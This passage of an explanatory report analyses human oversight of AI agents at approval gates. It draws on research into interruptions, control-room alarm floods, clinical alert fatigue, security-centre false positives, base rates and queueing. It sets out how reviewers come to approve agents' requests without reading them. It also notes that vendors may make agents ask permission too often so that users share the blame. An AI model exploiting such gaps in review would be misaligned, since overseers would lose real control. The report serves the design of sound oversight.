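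Such an estimate would be hard to produce, because researchers have measured different things under the same name. Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999) list studies that measured the number of pieces of information, the number of possible outcomes or the variety of the information. More recent work also considers how much time people have. Ten similar pages and ten unrelated ones are the same load if you count pages, but very different loads if you measure variety. Arnold et al. (2023), who reviewed ways of preventing overload, cite evidence that it harms the quality of decisions. They also mention a meta-analysis by Graf and Antoni, which combines results from many studies, but it examines which features of information are associated with overload at work, so it doesn't establish the shape of the curve either.

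There is good reason to believe that more information can make decisions worse, but much less reason to believe in a single curve with a turning point that a manager could look up. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, where nothing depended on the decision. The curve also describes the amount of information for a single decision. That fits Tom, who had 31 files for one decision, but it fits Ines badly, because she had too many requests, each with too little information. More context might help her judge each request but would also make it slower to read. Simulations of how often agents should pass decisions to people have produced a similar curve, but they vary the escalation rate rather than the amount of information, so they don't confirm the older claim.

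### What an interruption does to the work in hand

Ines's requests also interrupt her own programming. How much harm interruptions do depends on what researchers measure. In the best-known experiment, interrupted people worked faster.

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager back from holiday with an inbox full of emails. Each participant answered three sets of twelve emails, one of them without interruptions. During the other two sets, a "supervisor" in another room phoned or sent a chat message about every two minutes, and the participant had to respond immediately. The supervisor's questions concerned human resources in one set, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party of 240.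 The order of the sets varied from person to person.

| Average result | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors in the emails | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (same scale) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
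| Effort (same scale) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The minutes exclude time spent on the supervisor's questions. Participants finished the emails about 10% faster when someone kept interrupting them, and they made no more errors. But their reported stress was between half and two thirds of a standard deviation higher, a moderate effect for psychology. Frustration, effort and the sense of time pressure rose too. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. Some of the gain also came from writing less, as the emails were about 7% shorter when the interruptions concerned the same subject as the emails.

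The finding that quality did not suffer rests on narrow measures. The researchers counted spelling mistakes, typing mistakes and errors such as misspelled names, and scored politeness by the number of greetings and polite words. The participants had a fact sheet with the answers. The experiment therefore shows that interrupted people can still write tidy emails, but it provides little evidence about work that requires judgement, such as deciding whether a liability clause is acceptable. Each set also lasted only about 20 minutes, and the researchers could not say whether people would get used to the interruptions or become more and more stressed. An employer would want to know this about someone who works with agents all week.

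In this paper's experiment, participants answered a dozen emails in less than 23 minutes while someone interrupted them throughout. The experiment did not measure how long people take to recover from an interruption, though articles on productivity often cite the paper for the claim that they need 23 minutes. The researchers called for better measurements of how people work just after an interruption.

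In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) studied how interruptions affect people who have to keep their place in a task. They taught 300 students a cycle of seven small decisions, ordered by the letters of the word UNRAVEL. At U, for instance, the student had to say whether a character on the screen was underlined or in italics, and at R whether it was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. After six steps on average, a box appeared and the student had to type a short code into it before carrying on.

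For 200 of the students, the code had four characters and took 4.4 seconds to type. Immediately afterwards, they chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. The other 100 typed only two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step of the task. Their error rate still rose from 2.0% to 4.3%. In both groups, the effect was gone by the second step.

Students who were on the correct step judged the colour or the typeface as accurately after an interruption as before. The interruptions made them lose their place but left their general ability to concentrate intact. When they did lose their place, they usually resumed close to the right step, and they repeated the previous step more often than they skipped one.

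In the experiment, each short interruption raised the chance of a slip by about 4 percentage points. If that carried over to Ines, the forty requests she answered by half past nine would have caused between one and two extra slips in her own work, such as forgetting to save a file or repeating a change she had already made. The true number could be lower, because the experimenters told students who scored above 90% to go faster, which encourages mistakes, and because a programmer can usually see on the screen where she left off. It could also be higher, because her interruptions are longer, and reading about a clean-up script draws her further from her work than typing two letters. A company can't assume that short requests are harmless, since a permission prompt that takes three seconds to answer can still cause a mistake in something else.

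In *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses at two teaching hospitals in Sydney for 505 hours as they gave 4,271 medications to 720 patients. The observers recorded each interruption and each lapse in procedure, such as poor hygiene. They then compared their observations with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

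Nurses were interrupted in 53% of medication administrations. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors and a 12.1% increase in procedural failures. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3% of administrations without an interruption and in 38.9% of those with three. The second figure is fairly close to the 36% or so that three successive increases of 12.7% would produce. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors than their less experienced colleagues.

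The main reason for caution is that the interruptions were not assigned at random. A patient in a difficult condition may need complicated medicines and also lead more people to ask the nurse questions. The association held regardless of differences between nurses and between the two hospitals, but a busy hour on the ward could still produce both interruptions and errors. The result for three interruptions also rests on only about 175 administrations. Unlike the laboratory experiments, though, the study involved trained people doing their own jobs, with outcomes that matter. It is the best reason here to protect staff from agents' questions during tasks where a slip is dangerous.

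It also appears to contradict Mark and colleagues, who found no additional errors. The tasks explain much of the difference. A nurse must carry out steps in the right order, check the patient's identity and remember which steps are complete, which is close to what Altmann's students had to do. Someone answering short emails can reread the message and continue. In experiments by Speier and colleagues, interruptions improved people's performance on simple decisions and worsened it on complex ones. Altmann and colleagues cite studies in which interruptions reduced errors by making people more alert or breaking up a monotonous task. An occasional question from an agent could therefore help someone watching a quiet screen.

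### What an interruption does to the answer

Most of these experiments measure how much an interruption harms the task it disturbs. With an approval gate, the interruption is itself the safety check, so a company needs to know how well Ines judged the clean-up script as well as how quickly she returned to her code. Mark's participants were interrupted with questions about hot dogs, and the paper reports how long they took to answer but not whether they answered correctly. Altmann's students only had to copy a code, which required little judgement.

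Sophie Leroy's *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009) reports two experiments that measured performance on the task people switch to. The results indicate that people must stop thinking about one task before they can do well on the next, and that they find this difficult when the first task is unfinished. Leroy calls the attention that stays on the first task "attention residue".

In the experiment described in the British Psychological Society's magazine, participants worked on a word task and then appraised job applicants' CVs. Those who had finished the word task under time pressure appraised the CVs better than both those who had not finished it and those who had finished it without time pressure. The people under time pressure were also the most confident that they had fully completed the word task. Leroy argues that a deadline gives people a sense of closure, which frees them to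 concentrate on something new.

Appraising a CV means making a judgement from documents, so it is much more like reviewing an agent's work than copying a code is. This suggests that approval gates may lead to poor reviews. A request that arrives while Ines is in the middle of a function makes her leave a task unfinished, and people who did that performed poorly on the next task. If she runs four agents, the other three are also waiting or still working, so she hardly ever has everything finished. When she goes back to her own code, the agent whose request she has just approved has not finished either. However, Leroy's participants switched only once, from one substantial task to another, so the study doesn't show how much attention stays on earlier tasks when someone makes forty short switches in half an hour.

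Leroy and Schmidt (2016) later studied interruptions explicitly in *The effect of regulatory focus on attention residue and performance during interruptions*. They started from the same idea, that people have to let go of the interrupted task to do well on the interrupting one. They examined whether this depends on "regulatory focus", meaning whether someone approaches a task as a chance to gain something or as a duty to avoid mistakes. This is relevant to reviewers because a developer who wants to finish a feature and a lawyer who wants to prevent a lawsuit may not let go of their work equally easily.

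Other evidence suggests that an interruption does not always make a decision worse. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, researchers tracked how participants gathered information for a choice and interrupted them partway through. The participants did not change how they gathered information, and the quality of their choices did not fall overall. They seem to have remembered part of what they had seen before the interruption and combined it with what they looked at afterwards. The interruption came in the middle of the decision, so the finding applies to someone like Tom, who might leave a review to take a telephone call and then come back to it. It does not cover how well he handles the call.

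Reviewers therefore face two risks. An agent's request can cause a slip in the work it interrupts, and that work can itself be a safety check, as when a question about T-shirts reaches Ruth halfway through a contract. The unfinished work can also make her answer to the agent worse. The evidence for the first risk is stronger, but the second matters more at an approval gate, and a company will miss it if it measures only how fast people return to their own work.

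### From human senders to agents

The interruptions in these studies came from colleagues, who have reasons to hold back that agents lack. A doctor who notices a nurse counting tablets, for instance, may wait a minute. The observers in Sydney therefore recorded the interruptions that remained after people had used some tact. An agent that can't tell when a person is busy could interrupt at worse moments. If so, the hospital figures understate the harm that the same number of questions from agents would do.

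In the laboratory, by contrast, the experimenters interrupted on a schedule, regardless of how the participant was getting on. That makes the experiments less like an ordinary office and more like work with agents. The pace is also comparable. Mark's participants had a question every two minutes and Altmann's students had a code to type roughly every 17 seconds of work, while Ines gets a request every 45 seconds. The experiments cannot reproduce the length of a working week, since a session lasted at most an hour and a half.

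Participants also had to respond at once, whereas many of an agent's requests can wait. Simon's father taught him never to sign in the presence of a salesman, a rule Simon valued because it gives a slow listener time to find the hole in a fast talker's argument. A reviewer can apply the rule more easily to a fluent agent than to a salesman, because it isn't rude to keep an agent waiting. Choosing when to answer doesn't fully prevent interruptions, though, because people who can check their messages at any time may interrupt themselves.

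Research on email shows how messages that take little effort to send can affect people over a longer period. *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* (2016) followed 40 office workers for two working weeks, using software that logged their computer activity, sensors that measured signs of stress, and daily surveys. The more time people spent on email, the less productive they felt and the more stressed they were. Difficulty focusing accounted for the link with productivity. But people may also turn to email on days when they can't concentrate, and the workers rated their own productivity. People usually have to reply to emails and seldom have to approve actions such as deletions, so the study is better evidence about strain than about how well people make approval decisions.

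Kevin Pu and colleagues directly observed interruptions by an AI agent in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025). They built a programming assistant that watched what people did in their code editor and offered help without being asked. Eighteen participants tried three versions. The versions that offered help unprompted made people more efficient than one that only responded to instructions, but they also disrupted people's work. The disruption was smaller when the software showed what the agent was doing and which part of the code it was referring to. The study was too small, and its programming tasks too short, to show how common or serious such disruption is in a company. Participants could also ignore the agent's help, whereas a request at an approval gate leaves the agent stuck until somebody answers.

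## What happened in hospitals, control rooms and security centres when alerts outran staff?

Most of the interruptions in the research above came from people, but hospitals, refineries and computer security teams were dealing with interruptions from machines long before anyone used AI agents. Their machines can send dozens of alerts about possible problems while a person is still looking into the first. Staff in each field missed or dismissed warnings that mattered, and the results of some remedies are known.

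### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed production at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, part of the refinery exploded. Staff had faced "a barrage of alarms" throughout, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The official investigation counted 275 alarms for two operators in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

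The alarms were only part of the cause. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up behind it and overflowed into pipes that could not hold it. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary of the investigation, also lists poor maintenance, a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The screens gave operators no overview of the process, so they had to work out what was wrong from the alarms, but no one can read a new alarm every 2.4 seconds, let alone act on it.

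### Limits on the number of alarms

Two documents now define how many alarms are too many. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, published its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their main limits.

| Measure for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
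|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. It typically starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because an operator can't tell what to do first if everything is marked urgent. These figures come from an older edition of EEMUA's guide than *Alarm Systems* (2024).

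The target average of one alarm every ten minutes is based on an estimate of how long a proper response takes. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant return to normal before dealing with the next alarm. However, a plant can meet this target and still have a flood of alarms. The 275 alarms at Milford Haven would average slightly less than one every ten minutes if they were counted over two days with no other alarms. A plant therefore also needs the limits on peaks and floods, since operators depend on alarms most when something is going wrong.

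Ines at Tolland Pumps received forty requests in half an hour, or about thirteen every ten minutes, which would count as a flood in a control room. Control-room limits do not apply directly to her work, because her requests take a minute to read and an alarm takes ten minutes to resolve. The IChemE Safety Centre advises industries without large central control rooms to adjust the numbers. But a company can use the same method. It can decide how long a proper answer takes, then work out how many requests a person can handle.

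Plants can reach these limits. Honeywell's *Best Practices in Alarm Management* (2009), a presentation by a maker of control systems, reports data from working plants that met the recommended average and kept to it. But the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that companies may have to cut their alarms by a factor of ten and struggle to do so while preserving operators' understanding of the plant. An operator who receives few alarms may forget how the plant works, as Farid forgot how the payment matching worked.

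### Why it usually pays to ignore an alert

People may ignore alerts even when they have time to read them, because most alerts are wrong. Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose Tolland Pumps' agents take 1,000 actions in a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector flags 90% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
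| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are real is 9 ÷ (9 + 99), or about 8%. The detector classifies nine out of ten actions correctly, but eleven out of twelve of its alerts are false because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. The base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful, is 1% here.

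A reviewer who dismisses all 108 alerts without reading them is right 99 times, or 92% of the time. A careful reviewer would still let 92% of the flagged actions go ahead, so you can't tell from a high approval rate, such as the 93% for Claude Code's permission prompts, whether reviewers are reading what they approve.

Reading the alerts may still be worthwhile for the company. At two minutes each, they take 3 hours and 36 minutes to read, or 24 minutes for each harmful action found, and losing a folder of customers' drawings would cost the company far more than that much of a reviewer's time. But the loss may fall on someone other than the reviewer, weeks later, and to the reviewer, opening eleven out of twelve alerts is a waste of time.

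Making the detector catch every harmful action would barely help, since only 10 of 109 alerts would then be real. Reducing the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged from 10% to 1% would leave about 19 alerts, of which 9 are real. When harm is rare, the number of false alerts largely determines whether alerts are worth reading. In practice, a detector that flags fewer actions also tends to miss more harmful ones, so the threshold for passing an agent's decision to a person has to balance false alerts against missed harm.

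*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect people who investigate alerts. Participants judged whether simulated warnings of network attacks were genuine. For one group, 50% of the warnings were false, and for the other, 86% were. The group with more false warnings was 40% slower, and its precision (the share of warnings it judged genuine that were in fact genuine) was 47% lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they recognised the genuine warnings.

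The lower precision could simply result from a smaller share of the warnings being genuine. People might recognise 80% of genuine warnings and wrongly believe 20% of false ones. If 50 of 100 warnings are genuine, they make 40 correct reports and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 80%. If only 14 are genuine, they make about 11 correct reports and 17 wrong ones, and their precision falls to 39%. A manager who saw only their reports might wrongly conclude that they had become careless, even though their judgement had not changed.

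### How clinicians responded to reminders

Hospital and clinic software warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of vaccinations and tests. Clinicians override most of these messages. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations: clinicians receive too much information to pick out the messages that matter (cognitive overload), or they respond less to a message because they have seen it many times (desensitisation).

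Researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, someone who accepts 27% of reminders would accept 19% after one more per visit and 13% after two more. About a quarter of reminders repeated one the same clinician had already received for the same patient within the year. Each increase of five percentage points in that share was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance.

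The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. This is only weak evidence that workload is harmless, because yearly totals don't show how rushed someone was on a particular afternoon. The researchers also found no general sign of desensitisation, but they could track only six new reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of them, about flu vaccination, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. But in an earlier study they cite, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

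Like the Sydney study of nurses, this study didn't assign the reminder burden at random. A patient with several illnesses triggers more reminders and leaves the clinician less time for each. The statistical model adjusted for the number of illnesses but could not adjust for time pressure. A randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues cite, is better evidence that volume itself does harm. In that trial, each additional public health message per week reduced recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

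The study can't show how many overrides were mistakes. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. This could be reflex, but the patient may also have had the same good reason to refuse each time. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may act on a signal about as often as doing so has proved useful before, which psychologists call probability matching. At Tolland Pumps, a reviewer who did this would open 9 of the 108 alerts and, if they picked those nine at random, would find fewer than one of the harmful actions on average.

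Newer publications still report that clinicians override most alerts, although some of their figures are old. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a December 2025 review, cites Phansalkar and colleagues for override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings. Ancker and colleagues took the same range, for drug alerts in general, from a 2006 review. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, mentions override rates above 90% and warns that overriding can become a habit.

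The number of alerts is only one reason why staff tire of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from February 2026, clinicians complained about messages that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's record to do something else. Some said they felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A company that only asks its reviewers whether they feel tired would wrongly conclude that such people were coping well.

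*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a March 2026 review, includes cases in which hospital staff disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted them. Of the 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. These counts don't account for the size or quality of the studies, but they show that better patient monitoring can make nurses' work harder.

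### What security analysts mean by a false alarm

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's computer network for attacks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey of 20 people who do this work and interviews with 21 from seven centres. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate that 99% of the alarms at their centre are false, "but we still have to look at them". Other answers varied widely. One survey participant said that one in a hundred alerts was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate. Fourteen of the 20 survey participants agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts is overwhelming.

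An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that people in these centres don't see false positives as a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues think the disagreement is partly about what the term means. Many alarms that analysts call false are what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the software correctly detects an activity but the activity has a legitimate purpose. One customer sells folding tables called drop tables. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale sets off an alarm for an attack. The analysts can't switch off the alarm, because a real attack would contain the same words.

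Engineers can reduce genuine false alarms by improving the detector, but benign triggers disappear only if someone gives the software information about the business. If an agent at Tolland Pumps requests permission to delete a folder, a rule that flags deletions is working correctly, but the reviewer must know whether the folder holds temporary files or customers' drawings. Alahmadi and colleagues want alarms to include an explanation and context about the organisation. Even people in the same office may lack that context. Analysts at one centre investigated a surge of unusual traffic before they learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them.

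Too many false alarms can also make a company reluctant to let software act on the true ones. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new malware detector, part of a $1.6 million system, raised the alarm, and Target's team in Bangalore alerted colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues explain that most security centres avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could then disrupt the business.

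Fear of blame adds to the load. Analysts at outside security firms told the researchers that they report too much to their customers because a missed attack would make them look incompetent or lead to fines. A company that sells agents has a similar reason to make the agents ask permission too often, since the user then shares the blame if an action goes wrong.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from one security centre over four years. That is nearly 79,000 a day, more than any team could read. The researchers also had records of the attacks that succeeded. There were 11 in the same period, or roughly one for every 10 million alerts. The ratio makes the alerts look less useful than they were, because one attack can set off many alerts and other alerts record real attempts that failed.

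The centre protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users. In slides about the study, Yang (2024) identifies people as the bottleneck in detecting threats, since an attack usually occupies more than one analyst and takes 53 days on average to investigate afterwards. Successful break-ins had become much rarer since 2011 because of measures such as two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Such measures reduce the number of incidents analysts have to investigate, which a better alert filter does not.

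### When people look and still miss it

People also miss harmful items they do look at, if such items are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by having people search cluttered pictures for certain objects. Participants missed about 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

Even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* summarises an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images were mixed into their normal work, where cancer is rare. They missed only 12% of the same cancers in a set with many more positive cases. The effect is larger for objects that hardly ever appear. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening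 game whose players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

This rare-target effect doesn't always occur. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when signs of disease were rare, possibly because its task was fairly easy. All these studies also involve pictures. Someone reading a contract or a program has to reason about it as well as search it, and might be better or worse at noticing a rare fault.

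Low base rates, the rare-target effect and fatigue can all lead to the same wrong approval. If Ines has learned that warnings about scripts are nearly always false, she may dismiss one without opening it, even at nine in the morning when she is fresh. If she does open the script, the rare-target effect could still make her miss the deletion, because she hasn't seen a harmful script for months and stops looking too soon. Fatigue could make her click through a request after forty others when she would have read it at nine, and it is the only one of the three problems that a break would help with.

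Misses by the detector and the reviewer can also add up. The detector at Tolland Pumps misses one of the ten harmful actions each day. If a reviewer reads all 108 alerts but overlooks 30% of the harmful ones, the detector and reviewer together catch about six of the ten harmful actions and let about four through.

The obvious remedies for the rare-target effect have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review experiments that made people wait before they could answer, showed them which parts of a picture they had not looked at, or split the picture in half. None of these removed the effect, and results for having two people search were mixed. So a forced delay on the "allow" button may not help reviewers notice what they are overlooking. Inserting known targets that resembled the real ones did help, and seeding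 errors in a review stream is based on the same idea.

### What reduced the problem

Most remedies aim to send people fewer useless alerts. Plants usually start by looking for what engineers call bad actors, a small number of alarms that go off repeatedly for no good reason. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends this because fixing a few of them can remove a large part of the load. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time and is safer than turning it off for good.

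Under HSE's stricter test, every alarm must be useful, have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Many hospital alerts would fail this test. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt about patients' home medicines that was meant for staff admitting patients to hospital but also appeared to outpatient doctors who opened the record. Like the agents that asked the wrong person for T-shirts, the prompt interrupted people who couldn't act on it.

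Ancker and colleagues report that pharmacists at one children's hospital overrode 86% of drug alerts after the hospital retired irrelevant ones, down from 93%. The share they acted on therefore doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this may only mean that they had fewer useless alerts to dismiss. If pharmacists act on seven of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they act on seven of the remaining 50, which is also 14%. Removing useless alerts saves time, but the higher share doesn't prove that pharmacists paid more attention to the rest.

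The same problem affects a larger reduction at another hospital, reported in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. Staff there received 48 alerts for each patient admitted, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them. If it removed only insignificant alerts, about four of the remaining 12 would matter, compared with four of 48 before, but two-thirds would still be insignificant.

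Hospitals have also sorted alerts into levels. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study from August 2026, 97% of mandatory alerts led to an intercepted prescription, compared with 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. Reminders made up 42% of the alerts, so removing them would have spared staff almost half the alerts while losing few interceptions. The result for mandatory alerts is less impressive than it looks, because prescribers may have to comply with them whether or not they understand them.

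Narrow targeting can make alerts more credible. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about certain painkillers for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process those drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of these warnings, far more than usual for drug alerts. Acceptance ranged from 96% in emergency care to 43% in rheumatology, so the same alert can suit one group of staff much better than another.

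All these measures have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, notes that alert levels, required justifications for overrides and AI that suppresses alerts have been shown to be feasible only at single sites. How often clinicians accept recommendations is also a poor measure of success, since they can accept a bad one by reflex as easily as override a good one.

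### How agents differ from alarms

An alarm reports a condition, such as high pressure in a vessel, and the operator has to find the cause and decide what to do. At an approval gate, the agent has already selected an action, and the reviewer has to approve or reject it. Because this takes only a click, reviewers can keep up with a rate of requests that would overwhelm control room operators, even if they don't consider any of the requests.

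Ignoring an alarm also has different consequences from ignoring an agent's request for approval. The liquid at Milford Haven kept rising while the operators tried to make sense of the alarms, whereas an agent at an approval gate waits. An organisation can therefore let an agent's requests queue up, provided that nobody is under pressure to clear them.

Hospital alerts are a closer comparison, because the clinician often has to click something to continue. But a doctor who overrides a drug alert is standing by their own decision and knows the reasons for it. Ines didn't write the clean-up script and doesn't know why the agent is trying to run it. Doctors may override many alerts because they have information the software lacks, but this is less likely to explain why people who supervise agents approve so many requests.

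Unlike a pressure alarm, an agent can also answer questions about its actions. Ines could ask which files the script deletes. A reviewer might also tell an agent once that a certain folder holds temporary files, which could solve some of the problems that security analysts described. However, each explanation takes time to read and comes from the same software whose judgement is in question, as did the summary Tom relied on.

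Finally, agents improve much faster than refinery equipment, which makes the base-rate problem worse. Suppose the harmful share of agents' actions falls next year from ten in every 1,000 to one, and Tolland Pumps keeps the same detector. The detector would still produce about 101 alerts a day, but on average fewer than one would be real. The company would be safer, but its reviewers would have even less reason to read the alerts.

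## How many agents can one person supervise?

A company can work out its limit the way a control room does, from the time a proper response takes. If a request takes two minutes to answer properly, a reviewer can answer 30 an hour. Fifteen agents that each ask twice an hour would fill that hour completely, which is too many in practice because requests arrive at irregular times. A reviewer who works at the limit builds up a queue in busy moments and never has the spare time to clear it.

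### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose Tom at Tolland Pumps stops writing code and spends his whole day answering agents' requests. The arrival rate, λ (lambda), is the average number of requests that reach him in an hour. The service rate, μ (mu), is the number he could answer in an hour if he always had another one waiting. His utilisation, λ/μ, is the fraction of his time he spends answering requests. Ten agents send him 20 requests an hour and he can answer 30, so he is busy for 20/30, or 67%, of the time.

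In the simplest model of a queue, the average time between sending a request and getting the answer is:

average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

With ten agents, the average time an agent waits for an answer is 1/(30 − 20) of an hour, or six minutes, including the two Tom spends on the request itself. With fourteen agents, it is 1/(30 − 28) of an hour, or 30 minutes. Adding four agents increases the number of requests by 40% but makes the average time five times as long.

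Little's law, a theorem by the mathematician John Little, converts these times into the length of the queue:

average number of open requests = λ × average time

With ten agents, two requests are open on average (20 an hour × 0.1 hours), including any that Tom is working on, and with fourteen agents, 14 are open (28 × 0.5). The law holds for almost any queue that isn't steadily growing or shrinking, whatever the pattern of arrivals. A manager can therefore use real data to work out how long requests stay open, without timing each one. If an inbox receives 28 requests an hour and usually has 14 open, a request stays open for half an hour on average.

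| Agents | Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average time to an answer | Average open requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 12 | 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 14 | 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 14 |
| 16 | 32 | 107% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

With sixteen agents, Tom gets two more requests an hour than he can answer, so he ends an eight-hour day with about sixteen unanswered, and the backlog grows each day. With fifteen agents, requests would take up exactly all of his time, but the queue would still never settle at a steady length, because his inbox would sometimes be empty for a few minutes and he would have no spare time later to make up for those idle minutes.

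The model assumes one reviewer, requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that nobody withdraws a request. It also assumes a particular spread of answering times, in which most requests take less than the average and a few take much longer. The results are long-run averages, so if Tom started with an empty inbox and fourteen agents, it would take more than one working day for his open requests to reach the average of fourteen.

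The least realistic assumption is that Tom works at the same speed however long the queue is. He could cut his time per request from two minutes to one, but only by reading less. He could then answer 60 requests an hour, the queue would disappear, and even sixteen agents would get their answers in just over two minutes.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive this behaviour from a mathematical model of people who review AI-generated work. With fourteen requests open, every extra minute Tom spends on one delays the other thirteen. The more requests are waiting, the more total delay a careful check adds, so a reviewer who wants to keep that delay down will check fewer items and spend less time on each. The result is theoretical and uses no data on real reviewers, but it suggests that people may check less when busy even if they are neither tired nor lazy.

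### Why variable requests and bursts make it worse

Two reviewers with the same utilisation can have very different queues. A common approximation for the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is:

wait ≈ utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (A + S) / 2 × average answering time

A measures how irregular the gaps between requests are, and S measures how much answering times vary. Each is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the average. Both are 1 in the simple model. For ten agents, the formula gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 minutes of waiting, as in the earlier example.

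Only the irregularity changes in the next table. In every row, Tom has the same number of requests and needs an average of two minutes for each.

| Average wait before Tom starts | Ten agents | Fourteen agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every request takes exactly two minutes | 2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Answering times vary as in the simple model | 4 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Nine in ten take one minute, the tenth takes eleven | 6.5 minutes | 45.5 minutes |
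| As in the simple model, but requests come in bursts (A = 4) | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |

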